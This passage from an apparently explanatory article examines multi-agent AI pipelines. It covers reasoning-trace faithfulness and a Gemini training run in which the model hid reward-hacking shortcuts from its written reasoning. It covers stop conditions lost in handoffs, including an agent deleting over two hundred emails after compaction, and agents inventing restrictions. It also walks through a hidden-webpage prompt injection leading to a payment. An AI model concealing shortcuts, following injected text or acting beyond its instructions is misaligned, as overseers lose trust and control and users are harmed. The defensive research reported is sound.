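A positive value means the message helps, and a negative value means it hurts. The value depends on the other messages in the set and on the receiver, so the same text could help or do nothing elsewhere. To estimate it, the researchers stored the messages and ran the integrator many times with and without each one. Repetition matters because identical input doesn't always produce the same answer. Two runs on the same messages disagreed about 2% of the time with Google's Gemma 4 31B and about 7% of the time with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

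The clearest example is a metalworking question from MaScQA, a materials science benchmark. A mill cold-rolls a slab 250 mm thick, using rolls 450 mm in diameter with a bite angle of 10°. How much can one pass reduce the thickness? Answers between 6.60 and 7.40 mm count as correct. All five agents gave wrong answers: 1.73, 3.45, 11.03, 17.45 and 39.67 mm.

The message that answered 1.73 also contained a formula, in which the maximum reduction is the radius of the roll times the squared tangent of the bite angle:

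225 × tan²(10°) ≈ 7.00 mm.

That falls in the accepted range, though the message does not include a calculation of the figure. With all five messages, the integrator was right in 13 of 40 new runs. Without this message, it was right in 0 of 20, so the message's value was about +0.33. The message with the answer 39.67 had the opposite effect. Without it, the integrator was right in 19 of 20 runs, which gives a value of about −0.63. The researchers picked this example because it has both effects in one set of messages, so it is not typical.

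The researchers took 73 wrong-answer messages that had appeared to help Gemma and retested each in 20 new comparisons. The benefit held up for 34 of them. Based on control messages, at most 11 to 21 would be expected to hold up by chance, depending on how the researchers scored the controls. Replacing helpful wrong messages with neutral text of the same length lowered accuracy by 20 points, so the benefit didn't come merely from a longer prompt.

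The finding is limited in scope. Without SciBench, one of the five benchmarks, only 19 messages passed, fewer than the most cautious estimate of what chance could produce. For gpt-oss, 3 of 23 candidates passed, two of them mainly because outputs were cut off. Most wrong messages had little effect. On average, a wrong message raised accuracy by 0.4 points with Gemma and lowered it by 1.7 points with gpt-oss.

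The arrangement as a whole also did not clearly improve scores. Gemma scored 0.3 points lower with five messages than when solving the problems alone, a difference indistinguishable from zero. On a larger set of problems, gpt-oss scored 1.7 points higher with messages than alone. The lone solver had a different prompt, so neither figure isolates the effect of the messages.

A pipeline could still benefit from picking out the useful errors before the receiver reads them. The researchers tried removing one message from each set by various rules and compared the results with removing one at random. Choosing the message by running the integrator repeatedly and grading its answers against the known solutions gained 2.6 points, but a deployed system doesn't have the solutions. The practical rules had gains indistinguishable from zero, at 0.15 points for a trained ranking model, 0.04 for a language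 model acting as judge, and 0.06 for the senders' stated confidence. The researchers didn't test models trained to grade reasoning step by step, which might do better.

Watching what the integrator reuses doesn't help either. It picked up distinctive numbers from helpful and harmful wrong messages at nearly the same rate.

The study did find one easy improvement, which was to put the reasoning before the proposed answer. The original message format put the answer first, and because a language model writes from left to right, it had to commit to an answer before writing out any of the work. When the researchers reversed the order on 240 problems that Gemma could solve alone, the share of wrong answers fell from 52.0% to 32.5%. Some of the "useful errors" may exist only because of the original order, since the researchers didn't measure how much the reordered messages helped the integrator.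 The research agent's schema should likewise put the expiry date and the source first and the verdict last.

### Does the trace explain the answer?

In the message about the steel slab, the formula gives 7.00 mm and the stated answer is 1.73 mm, so the formula can't have produced the answer. Researchers call a trace or rationale faithful if it reflects what led the model to its conclusion, but the way a model generates text doesn't guarantee that it will.

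In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning traces disclose what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A reader of the other traces would have seen an ordinary argument for the hinted option.

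Those models are long out of date, but the concern remains. A newer benchmark, CoTControl, measures how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model that can change its written reasoning on request could also leave out something that influenced it, though having the ability doesn't show that a model does so unprompted.

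Faithfulness matters more when the receiver can't check the sender's reasoning. If the receiver can check each step, it can treat the reasoning as an argument, which may be sound however the sender reached its view. The rolling formula helped the integrator in this way. A receiver that can't check the steps has to treat the reasoning as testimony about how the sender reached its view, and that testimony is worthless if it is unfaithful. The analyst has no access to the supplier's documents, so when it reads that there is a renewal dated 16 March, it learns only that the research agent wrote this.

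Including the reasoning also makes a claim more persuasive. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini abandoned its answers to factual questions more often when peers gave reasons than when they gave only answers. The harmful message in the rolling problem may have worked the same way. In it, the sender compared two figures, 3.42 mm and 39.67 mm, and explicitly chose the larger. Every wrong answer the integrator gave in the original runs was one of those two figures. But the researchers removed whole messages, so they can't tell which part of the text caused the harm.

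A long trace can also include private details from the supplier's file. A designer can keep these out of a schema, and a sender can leave them out of a two-line rationale, but they are harder to keep out of a raw trace because the model writes it before anyone has decided what the next agent should see. If the analyst belongs to another company, forwarding the trace also discloses its contents to that company.

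### When training grades the reasoning

Developers might hope to fix misleading traces by training models to write better ones, but this can backfire. Suppose that reinforcement learning gives a coding model 1 point whenever its program passes a set of tests. Working honestly, it passes 60% of the time. It can also take a shortcut, such as writing code that merely recognises the tests, and pass every time. To discourage this, the developers subtract 0.5 whenever the trace mentions a shortcut. The average rewards are then:

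- honest work: 0.6
- a shortcut that the trace mentions: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- a shortcut that the trace does not mention: 1

The penalty makes honest work earn more reward than a shortcut the model mentions. But a shortcut it doesn't mention earns the most, and the model can stop mentioning a shortcut by changing only what it writes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning traces, while solution features that typically accompany shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the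 trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures measure different things, and the 61% is easy to misread. Suppose the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as their typical features did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Openly mentioned shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so most of the drop in wording would have come from the model using fewer telltale words about each shortcut. Someone monitoring the traces by searching for such words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

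In a comparable Google run where the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. This is one small experiment by one company, but the result is in the direction the reward arithmetic predicts. Dragan and Popa cite the experiment as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

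Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues from an analysis of incentives that training for reward can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't depend directly on the reasoning. One way this could happen is that reinforcement learning strengthens everything the model wrote on the way to a rewarded result. For example, suppose a research agent earns reward whenever a payment goes through. If it talks itself into treating an application as a renewal and the payment goes through, training makes that line of thought more likely. Its trace could still be faithful, since the bad argument did lead to the verdict. Baum's argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how strong the effect is in practice.

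### Writing for another agent

When one agent's reasoning becomes another agent's input, does having this new reader put the same pressure on the reasoning as a grader does?

In an ordinary deployed pipeline, the analyst's rejections shouldn't train the research agent to hide its doubts, because they don't change its underlying model. But if developers train the research agent to get its verdicts accepted, and the analyst reads the trace before deciding, then the analyst is in effect grading the trace. The research agent could then get more reward by leaving out doubts that make the analyst hesitate, just as Google's model could by not mentioning its shortcuts. Developers can create a milder version of this pressure without training by rewriting the research agent's prompt until the analyst stops objecting.

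Rewarding agents for the right final outcome is safer than rewarding them for acceptance. Zhu and colleagues came closer to rewarding outcomes when they trained debating agents to be accurate and to state calibrated confidence. Baum's argument would still apply wherever the outcome measure has a gap, for example if it counts completed payments and nobody checks the certificates afterwards.

The evidence on this question is indirect. Google's two runs varied whether a grader saw the reasoning, not whether another agent did. Chun and Ahmed studied fixed models, as did Yang and colleagues, so their experiments involved no pressure from training. A direct test would train two copies of a sender on the same tasks with the same reward, let the receiver read only one copy's traces, and count how often a doubt or shortcut that affected the answer appears in each copy's traces.

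Until someone has such results, it seems prudent to separate the text a model thinks in from the text it sends. The research agent can work in a trace that no receiver reads and no reward depends on, though the company may store it for auditors. The agent then writes a short rationale for the analyst. Training can still make that rationale too persuasive, but it can be compared with the trace. The rationale should name the step on which the verdict depends, here that the letter of 16 March counts as a renewal, and quote the supporting line in full.

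## Passing on limits, approvals and stop conditions

Suppose the analyst agent reads the quoted line and realises that the supplier has only applied for a renewal. Its message to the payment agent must now report this and forbid the payment until someone confirms that the supplier holds a valid certificate. A stop condition is an unmet requirement that forbids an action until a named party resolves it.

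The analyst might write, "No valid certificate. Do not pay until the certifying body confirms the renewal." If another agent shortens this before passing it on, the payment agent might read, "Certificate renewal in progress, to be confirmed." The short version is true and still mentions the gap, but it omits the instruction not to pay. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint drift, in which a rule still appears in a prompt or summary but no longer governs the action it was meant to control.

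### A record with four fields

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe*, describe a stop condition with four fields. For the missing certificate, the analyst could fill them in like this:

| Field | What it tells the receiver | The missing certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Whether the action is forbidden now | Payment forbidden |
| Unmet prerequisite | What has to be true first | A certificate that is valid on the day of payment |
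| Responsible authority | Who can resolve the problem | The certifying body, which decides on the renewal |
| Permitted fallback | What the receiver may do instead | Hold the money and ask the certifying body for its decision |

The shortened message keeps a trace of the prerequisite and loses the other three fields.

### Five ways to weaken an obstacle

Sun and colleagues tested how well such a condition is preserved in a handoff. Their tasks were invented office requests, such as exporting customer data or sharing a restricted document, and each had an obstacle such as a missing approval. A reviewer with all the information identified the obstacle, and a separate step wrote the handoff message. An executor that could not see the full policy then read the message and chose from a list of actions. The study covered 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The reviewer had found the obstacle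 in every episode, so later errors can't have come from the reviewer missing it.

When the message passed on the obstacle directly, the executor never chose a forbidden action. The researchers then had the message rewritten in five ways. They counted an obstacle as weakened if the message no longer made the action depend on it, either because details were missing or the requirement had become a caveat. Where they tried several versions of a rewrite, the table shows the most damaging one. The table's wording for the certificate is invented.

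| Rewriting | How it might read | Obstacle weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing the message repeatedly | "Supplier checked, renewal filed." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Deferring ownership to the next agent | "Payment agent to confirm the certificate if needed." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeating that the risk is low | "Everyone agrees this supplier is low risk." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitting the obstacle into a plan | "Pay on 4 May as planned, then follow up on the renewal." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
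| Citing a precedent | "We paid last year while a renewal was pending." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Repeated compression weakened the most obstacles, but deferring ownership led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. This may be because a message that defers ownership lets the executor choose whether to follow the requirement, and the executor also has a task to finish. The comparison is approximate because the two rates come from different sets of episodes.

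Compression did less damage when it had to keep the record's structure, weakening 27.8% of obstacles and leading to no forbidden actions. The rate of forbidden actions also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, including the undamaged messages, DeepSeek V4 Pro in thinking mode chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes, while GPT-5.4 mini never did, even though 22.7% of its messages had weakened the obstacle.

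### Repairing the message or checking the action

The researchers next ran each of 64 handoff messages, nearly all of them damaged, through two executor set-ups, for 128 runs per condition. Without a repair, executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs and recognised the obstacle in 6.2%. Restoring all four fields cut forbidden actions to 0.0% and raised recognition to 99.2%.

A related test with newly written messages restored one field at a time. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 81.2% to 73.4% with only the prerequisite restored, 21.9% with only the authority, 10.9% with only the fallback, and 0.0% with only the stop status. Telling the executor which prerequisite was missing therefore did little unless the message also indicated that the prerequisite mattered for the action.

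The stop status got a perfect score partly because the researchers had told the executor to treat the message as authoritative, to take a fallback if it contained an explicit obstacle, and to treat caveats as non-blocking. An executor with different instructions might ignore a stop label or take a caveat more seriously. The other fields also have uses that this test didn't measure. For example, a payment agent that receives only a stop status can't determine who can release the payment.

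Another remedy is to leave the message unchanged and have the executor check its authorisation before acting. With the same 64 messages, a mild instruction to do this cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. A stricter instruction, a permission lookup and an instruction to request human approval each cut them to 0.0%. These checks changed only how the executor responded, so 95.3% of the messages were still damaged.

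A company that looks only at payments would therefore see almost no difference between the two remedies. Suppose the payment agent receives "renewal in progress, to be confirmed", checks the rules and holds the money. The payment records look fine, but a purchasing agent that later reads the same message without checking the rules may place a new order with the supplier. Even within one pipeline, a damaged message can go unnoticed until someone removes the check. In one of the study's milder conditions, a light summary weakened 25.0% of obstacles without causing any forbidden actions. Pipeline tests should therefore score the message separately from the action that follows it.

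### Rules lost in ordinary summaries

The rates in these experiments don't show how often real handoffs go wrong, because the researchers designed the rewritings to weaken the obstacle and the tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions. More natural evidence comes from agents that summarise their own work when their context window fills up, a process called compaction. The agent then continues from the summary, so compaction is a handoff from an agent to its later self.

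In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue's account, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the resulting summary left out the instruction. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports that the agent then deleted more than two hundred messages.

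*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this kind of loss with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% to 59% by model. When the summary kept the rule, the rate was again 0%. The summaries were deliberately short, and the rule survived 88% of the time with a 300-word limit but 23% of the time with a 15-word limit.

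Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. For example, a payment agent that has lost the rule "Pay only suppliers with a valid safety certificate" has no other reason to refuse to pay an uncertified supplier.

Software can prevent this loss by keeping the rule outside the summary and reinserting it word for word after each compaction. In Chen's tests, this brought violations back to 0% and added about 47 tokens. Li and colleagues propose a more thorough design, in which software stores each rule with its scope, version and expiry date and checks critical actions against it. Under either design, the agent that shortens the analyst's message can't delete the ban on paying.

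Summaries can also add permissions. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, mainly studied three small open models on synthetic tasks with no attacker. Chu also tested two of them on a set of new tasks, where 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's claimed an approval that the record didn't support. For example, a summary might report that a manager approved an action but omit that the manager later withdrew the approval.

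Such false approvals were rare but sometimes led to unauthorised actions. When Chu planted a false approval in otherwise sound summaries, agents took the unauthorised action in 53 of 142 runs. Appending the correct permissions reduced that number only to 42, but replacing the false sentence with neutral text reduced it to 1. A pipeline that adds a stop record to a damaged message should therefore also remove any sentence that contradicts it.

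### Who has to act

The high rate of forbidden actions under deferred ownership resembles what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because someone else could deal with it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this effect in teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. Each team built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both.

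Teams of agents made less safe choices than a single agent with the same task. The programs that teams built caught a smaller share of sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. Teams were less likely to test the finished program or notice that it would miss patients. Agents on teams that did notice were also less likely to try to fix the problem, often because the fault was outside their assigned part.

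Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety nor requiring coders to report concerns to the manager reliably closed the gap. Making one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any file, helped more. Averaged over five models, the share of cases caught was 26 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points.

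The lead alone brought no improvement with Opus 4.1. In a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, its average gain was 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding the specification raised the gain to 8.5 points, less than the single agent's 12.4. The evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap was weaker in this task. The study covered only Claude models.

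Srinivasan and colleagues gave their lead the power to fix problems, but naming someone in a message doesn't give them that power. The certifying body can grant the renewal, but it won't know that a payment depends on its decision unless someone asks. The stop record for the certificate should therefore also assign a particular agent or employee to ask, and whoever is assigned needs the certifying body's contact details and the authority to keep the payment on hold.

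### Needless halts and forged stops

A stop field could make a pipeline halt when nothing is wrong, because agents sometimes invent restrictions. On the new tasks, 1.2% of the summaries from one of Chu's models and 2.4% from the other contained unsupported restrictions, such as a claim that publishing release notes needed approval. Even a low rate of false stops matters when real problems are rare. If 2% of suppliers lack a valid certificate and the pipeline wrongly stops 2% of the others, about half of all halts will be unnecessary.

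Vague rules seem to cause many of these mistakes. Chu originally told agents that "Some actions need approval." Chu then replaced this with a sentence limiting the requirement to actions named in the rules or the user's request, which cut unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. Agents requested necessary approvals about as often as before. However, the new sentence would be risky in a company where some requirements aren't written down.

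Specifying what an agent may change can reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful blocks. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the automatic permission checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change, such as only those belonging to a particular user. For actions that broke rules missing from the original request, the rate of wrongful approval fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. Wrongly blocked actions fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. The researchers derived the added sentences from the answer key, so these results show what the checks can do when someone has stated the rules completely.

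Leaving the decision to the agent has its own risks. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ unpredictably in how readily they hand a decision to a person, even within one model family. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as files the agents had no permission to edit. The agents almost always gathered enough evidence to recognise this, but about a third kept trying until they ran out of steps. Giving them a tool for requesting help cut that share from 34.0% to 6.7%, but led to a few premature requests. The tool's form also has a space for when work can resume, which would be a useful addition to the four fields. For the certificate, that would be when the certifying body confirms a renewal that covers the day of payment.

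An attacker could also forge a stop to block legitimate work. For example, a competitor might delay every payment by planting a false notice that the supplier's certificate has been withdrawn. A forged release is usually worse, because it lets the payment go through. The company can therefore let any agent raise a stop but allow only the named authority to lift it, through a channel that other agents can't write to. To limit nuisance stops, software could require each one to cite an existing company rule, and could alert a person if a stop isn't resolved within a day. The payment agent would still need a way to verify who sent a stop or release, because the text of a message can't prove it.

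## How a message can take control of its receiver, and how fixed fields limit this

A forged release can work because the payment agent reads every message as text and may follow instructions in it. A forger without access to the company's systems can still succeed by putting a sentence on a web page, if one agent reads the page and another acts on that agent's messages.

### From a web page to a payment

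Suppose the supplier wants its money without a certificate, and the research agent looks at the supplier's website as well as its files. The attack could go like this:

1. The supplier adds a sentence to its website that asks AI agents to arrange the payment. It hides the sentence from human visitors, for example by making the text the same colour as the background.
2. The research agent opens the page, so its model reads the sentence alongside the company's instructions.
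3. The model follows the sentence, since it processes both through the same internal mechanism, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains.
4. The research agent can't make payments, but it can write to the analyst. It includes the request in its message, either copied or in its own words.
5. The analyst repeats the request to the payment agent, whose instructions tell it to act on the analyst's decisions. The payment agent releases the money.

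Security engineers call an agent in the payment agent's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes a similar chain, in which an agent that receives a delegated task also inherits the trust of the agent that delegated it.

Attackers are already trying the first step. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The later steps can also repeat. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal testing system had found injections that spread like a computer worm. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that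 agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files, though only in simulations.

### Where the attacker gets in

In the website attack, the sender is a research agent that runs on the company's model with the company's instructions, but outside content misleads it. With a compromised sender, the attacker has changed the agent's instructions or software, so it can make consistent false claims, including in its answers to the analyst's follow-up questions. If the attacker instead alters the message in transit, both agents work normally.

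*GUARDIAN*, by Zhou, Wang and Yang, similarly distinguishes attacks on agents from attacks on communication, and separates both from false statements that arise without an attacker. The distinction matters because a defence against one kind of attack may not work against another.

### What experiments have measured

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin et al., ACL 2025) tested an attacker that could read and change messages on their way to one agent, but couldn't modify the agents themselves. Another language model wrote the changes, adapted them to that agent's role, and judged after each exchange how well they had worked.

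On coding tasks, the attacker tried to make the system add a function that scans the names of a user's files. On multiple-choice questions, it tried to change the answer to a different letter. The table gives the range of success rates across tasks.

| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Three agents in a chain | 77.4–98.5% |
| Three agents that all read one another's messages | 43.9–96.3% |
| MetaGPT, a pipeline of software roles | 75.7–100% |
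| ChatDev, messages to the two product executives | 0% |
| ChatDev, messages to the technology chief or the programmer | 45.4–69.3% |

Chains were the most vulnerable, probably because each agent heard from only one other. In group discussions, honest agents could challenge a changed answer, and most of the low attack success rates come from the multiple-choice questions, where the change was easy to notice. Timing also mattered. In one group set-up, the attack's success rate on biology questions was 43.9% when the attacker altered messages to the second of three speakers and 95.3% when it altered messages to the last.

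The researchers attribute ChatDev's rates of zero to its stricter design, which specifies the goal and output of each phase. This explanation would support restricting messages, but the researchers inferred it from ChatDev's code and didn't test it by loosening the restrictions. The two executives also take no direct part in the coding phase, where the attack succeeded. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, so the rates describe an older model.

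Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared several ways of attacking a system of six agents that analysed financial filings. Instructions in tool outputs, such as retrieved documents, succeeded in 43% of attempts, and instructions in messages between agents succeeded in 31%, even though the agents' prompts included an instruction to refuse unauthorised requests. These rates are somewhat high for their time because the researchers tested three models, all from 2024, and reported the highest success rate for each attack.

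The lower rate for messages is a little surprising, because *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 94.4% of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and 100% to attacks that exploit trust between agents. The two results are compatible, since an agent counts as vulnerable if an attack can ever work on it, even if most attempts fail.

Newer models resist individual attacks much better. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, gave an email agent running on GPT-5 mini 22,899 attacks that had beaten older models, and 2.83% worked. But an attacker can usually try again. A supplier that sends an invoice every week, for example, gets 52 attempts a year. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic for an attacker who adapted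 to Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets seem to resist even repeated attacks.

Repeating a prompt can also make an attack succeed. In a very small test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a prompt failed in all five trials against an agent that coordinated several subagents. When the researchers repeated the prompt up to 15 times per trial, it extracted sensitive information in three of five trials.

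### How much a field can carry

An attacker needs room to write an instruction. If a field permits N different values, it can carry at most log₂ N bits of information per message, where one bit is a choice between two possibilities. The fields from the certificate example differ enormously:

| Field | Permitted values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate status | 4 words | 2 bits |
| Confidence score | 101 whole percentages | 6.7 bits |
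| Expiry date within ten years | about 3,650 days | 11.8 bits |
| Free-text rationale | 500 characters, each one of 95 | about 3,300 bits |

The last figure counts every string of characters, including gibberish. Readable English carries closer to one bit per character, so 500 characters hold about 500 bits and a page or two holds thousands, which is still more than enough for an instruction. The status and the date together allow about 14,600 messages, none of which is a request to release money.

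A bare conclusion from a fixed list therefore gives an attacker the least room, and a confidence score adds only a little. The room that evidence gives depends on its form. A file number and a page number are as narrow as a date, but a quotation is free text, and in the example the supplier wrote it. Reasoning gives the most room. The sender may remove the attacker's words when rewriting them, but it may also add arguments for them. Room for argument helps an attacker. When He and colleagues made their attacker more persuasive by adding claims of expertise, supporting evidence and firmer demands, its success rate in one set-up rose from 19.5% to 40.7%.

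The same arithmetic applies to the gate described in *ChannelGuard* (2026), which compares each sentence in a message with 20 known attack phrases and reaches one of three decisions. The decision carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information about the text. This limits what an attacker can convey through the decision, but any text the gate lets through can still carry as much information as before.

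Messages that each carry little information can still leak a lot if an attacker can repeat the exchange. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes such a leak in CaMeL, a 2025 security design that blocks forbidden uses of secret data. Whether CaMeL blocks an attempt can depend on the secret, so each attempt reveals one bit. Because the surrounding software retries blocked attempts, an attacker could learn the whole secret. Learning a bank balance of up to a million pounds would take about 20 attempts. Designers should therefore limit the number of messages as well as the size of each.

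### Closed values and the open field beside them

If software rejects everything outside a closed set of values, a schema guarantees that no sentence from the supplier gets through, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen values are true. In the payment pipeline, choosing "valid" instead of "expired" is enough to release the money, even though that choice carries only one bit of information.

The same problem affects fields that accept an address or a file path. In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each repaired the same type of flaw. Each organisation ran a server that carries out tasks for agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The server sent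 requests to addresses supplied by an agent without checking where they led, so anyone who could steer the agent could point the server at internal systems. The flaw did not involve agents relaying instructions to one another.

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who also wrote the draft on MCP security cited above, reported all five flaws. *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, sets out the broader theory that an attacker can enter through one agent protocol and exploit the trust that another places in it. The lesson for message design is that a harmful address can be well formed, so software has to check what a value refers to. Syed's draft recommends checking when the server connects, because a name that led to a safe address in an earlier check may lead somewhere else by then.

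A schema with one free-text field offers much weaker protection. In the sample format from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the message type carries only 3 bits, but an attacker can write in the open content field or in a metadata field that accepts anything, and the receiver reads both.

Giving messages a standard structure does not necessarily restrict what they can say. MetaGPT's agents exchange standardised documents, such as requirements and design specifications. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) presents these documents as protection against prompt injection, but they contain prose, and He and colleagues' attacks on MetaGPT succeeded at least three-quarters of the time.

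### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

Simon Willison proposed a more thorough separation, the dual-model pattern. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools, but never reads the untrusted text. Even if an attacker's text completely deceives the quarantined model, that model can't act on it directly.

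Cheng and Tsao tested a simpler version. One agent read emails and wrote a summary, and a second agent, which could send emails, read only the summary. They used the 649 attacks that had succeeded against their single agent.

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent that first writes a structured summary | 92 (14.2%) |
| Separate reader and sender, free-text summary | 2 (0.3%) |
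| Separate reader and sender, structured summary | 0 |

Separation clearly accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. Adding the structured format, which had free-text fields for the summary and action items, changed the result by only two attacks, too few to show a benefit. Because models' outputs vary, some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence, so the table somewhat overstates how well all three designs work.

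In the full design, injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the summaries. The sender didn't act on it in these tests, but the researchers didn't try attacks written to survive summarising. They also didn't report how many legitimate tasks the agents completed. A safer version would replace the summary with values from a fixed set wherever the task allows.

CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on the dual-model pattern by having the privileged model write a program for the task from the user's request alone. For the certificate, the program might fetch the expiry date, compare it with the payment date, and pay the account on file if the certificate is still valid. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the quarantined model to read the certificate. An instruction in the supplier's letter can't add a step to the program, because the program is written before any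 model reads the letter.

This protection makes agents complete fewer tasks and use more tokens. Narisetty and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the injections that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. Garby and colleagues found a much larger drop on the benchmark's banking tasks, where switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. Payment tasks may be especially difficult because they often take an amount or a recipient from a document that someone outside the company wrote.

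### Labels that follow untrusted data

Separation stops the supplier from changing the plan, but the quarantined model can still return a false date. To limit the damage, software can label every value with its source and copy that label to anything calculated from the value. If an expiry date came from the supplier's letter, the conclusion "cover is current" also carries the supplier's label. Before the payment, the software checks whether a decision with that label may release money.

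Narisetty and colleagues trace this rule to a security model by Kenneth Biba from the 1970s. An agent that reads untrusted data drops to a lower level of trust, where it can't authorise an important action. Labels have to be broad for language models because nobody can tell which sentence in a conversation influenced an answer. In Garby and colleagues' design, a conversation takes on the labels of everything sent to the model in it. A program can avoid contaminating its main conversation by reading a document in a temporary copy, extracting one value and discarding the copy, though the value keeps its label.

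If applied strictly, the rule would block every payment in the certificate example, because all the evidence comes from the supplier. The company therefore has to name a trusted party that can raise a value's trust level, such as the certifying body or an employee who has checked that body's register. Attackers will target this exception.

If labels are right, they guarantee only that data doesn't flow where the policy forbids it. Someone has to assign the original label, and an employee who pastes a supplier's text into a request makes it look like the company's own. The deployed version of FIDES, a design similar to CaMeL, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. FIDES also offers an exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, because an attacker can convey little through them. A payment pipeline shouldn't use that exception for the certificate's status.

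Tracking labels correctly is hard even for specialists. Garby and colleagues show a leak in CaMeL with a program that sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if a secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable doesn't change, so CaMeL never labels it as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

They built an alternative with a computer-checked proof. Roughly, the proof shows that untrusted input can't affect the probabilities of trusted results. It makes an exception where the program explicitly marks a value as more trusted, and it doesn't rule out the input affecting whether the program finishes. On the banking tasks, an agent built this way completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

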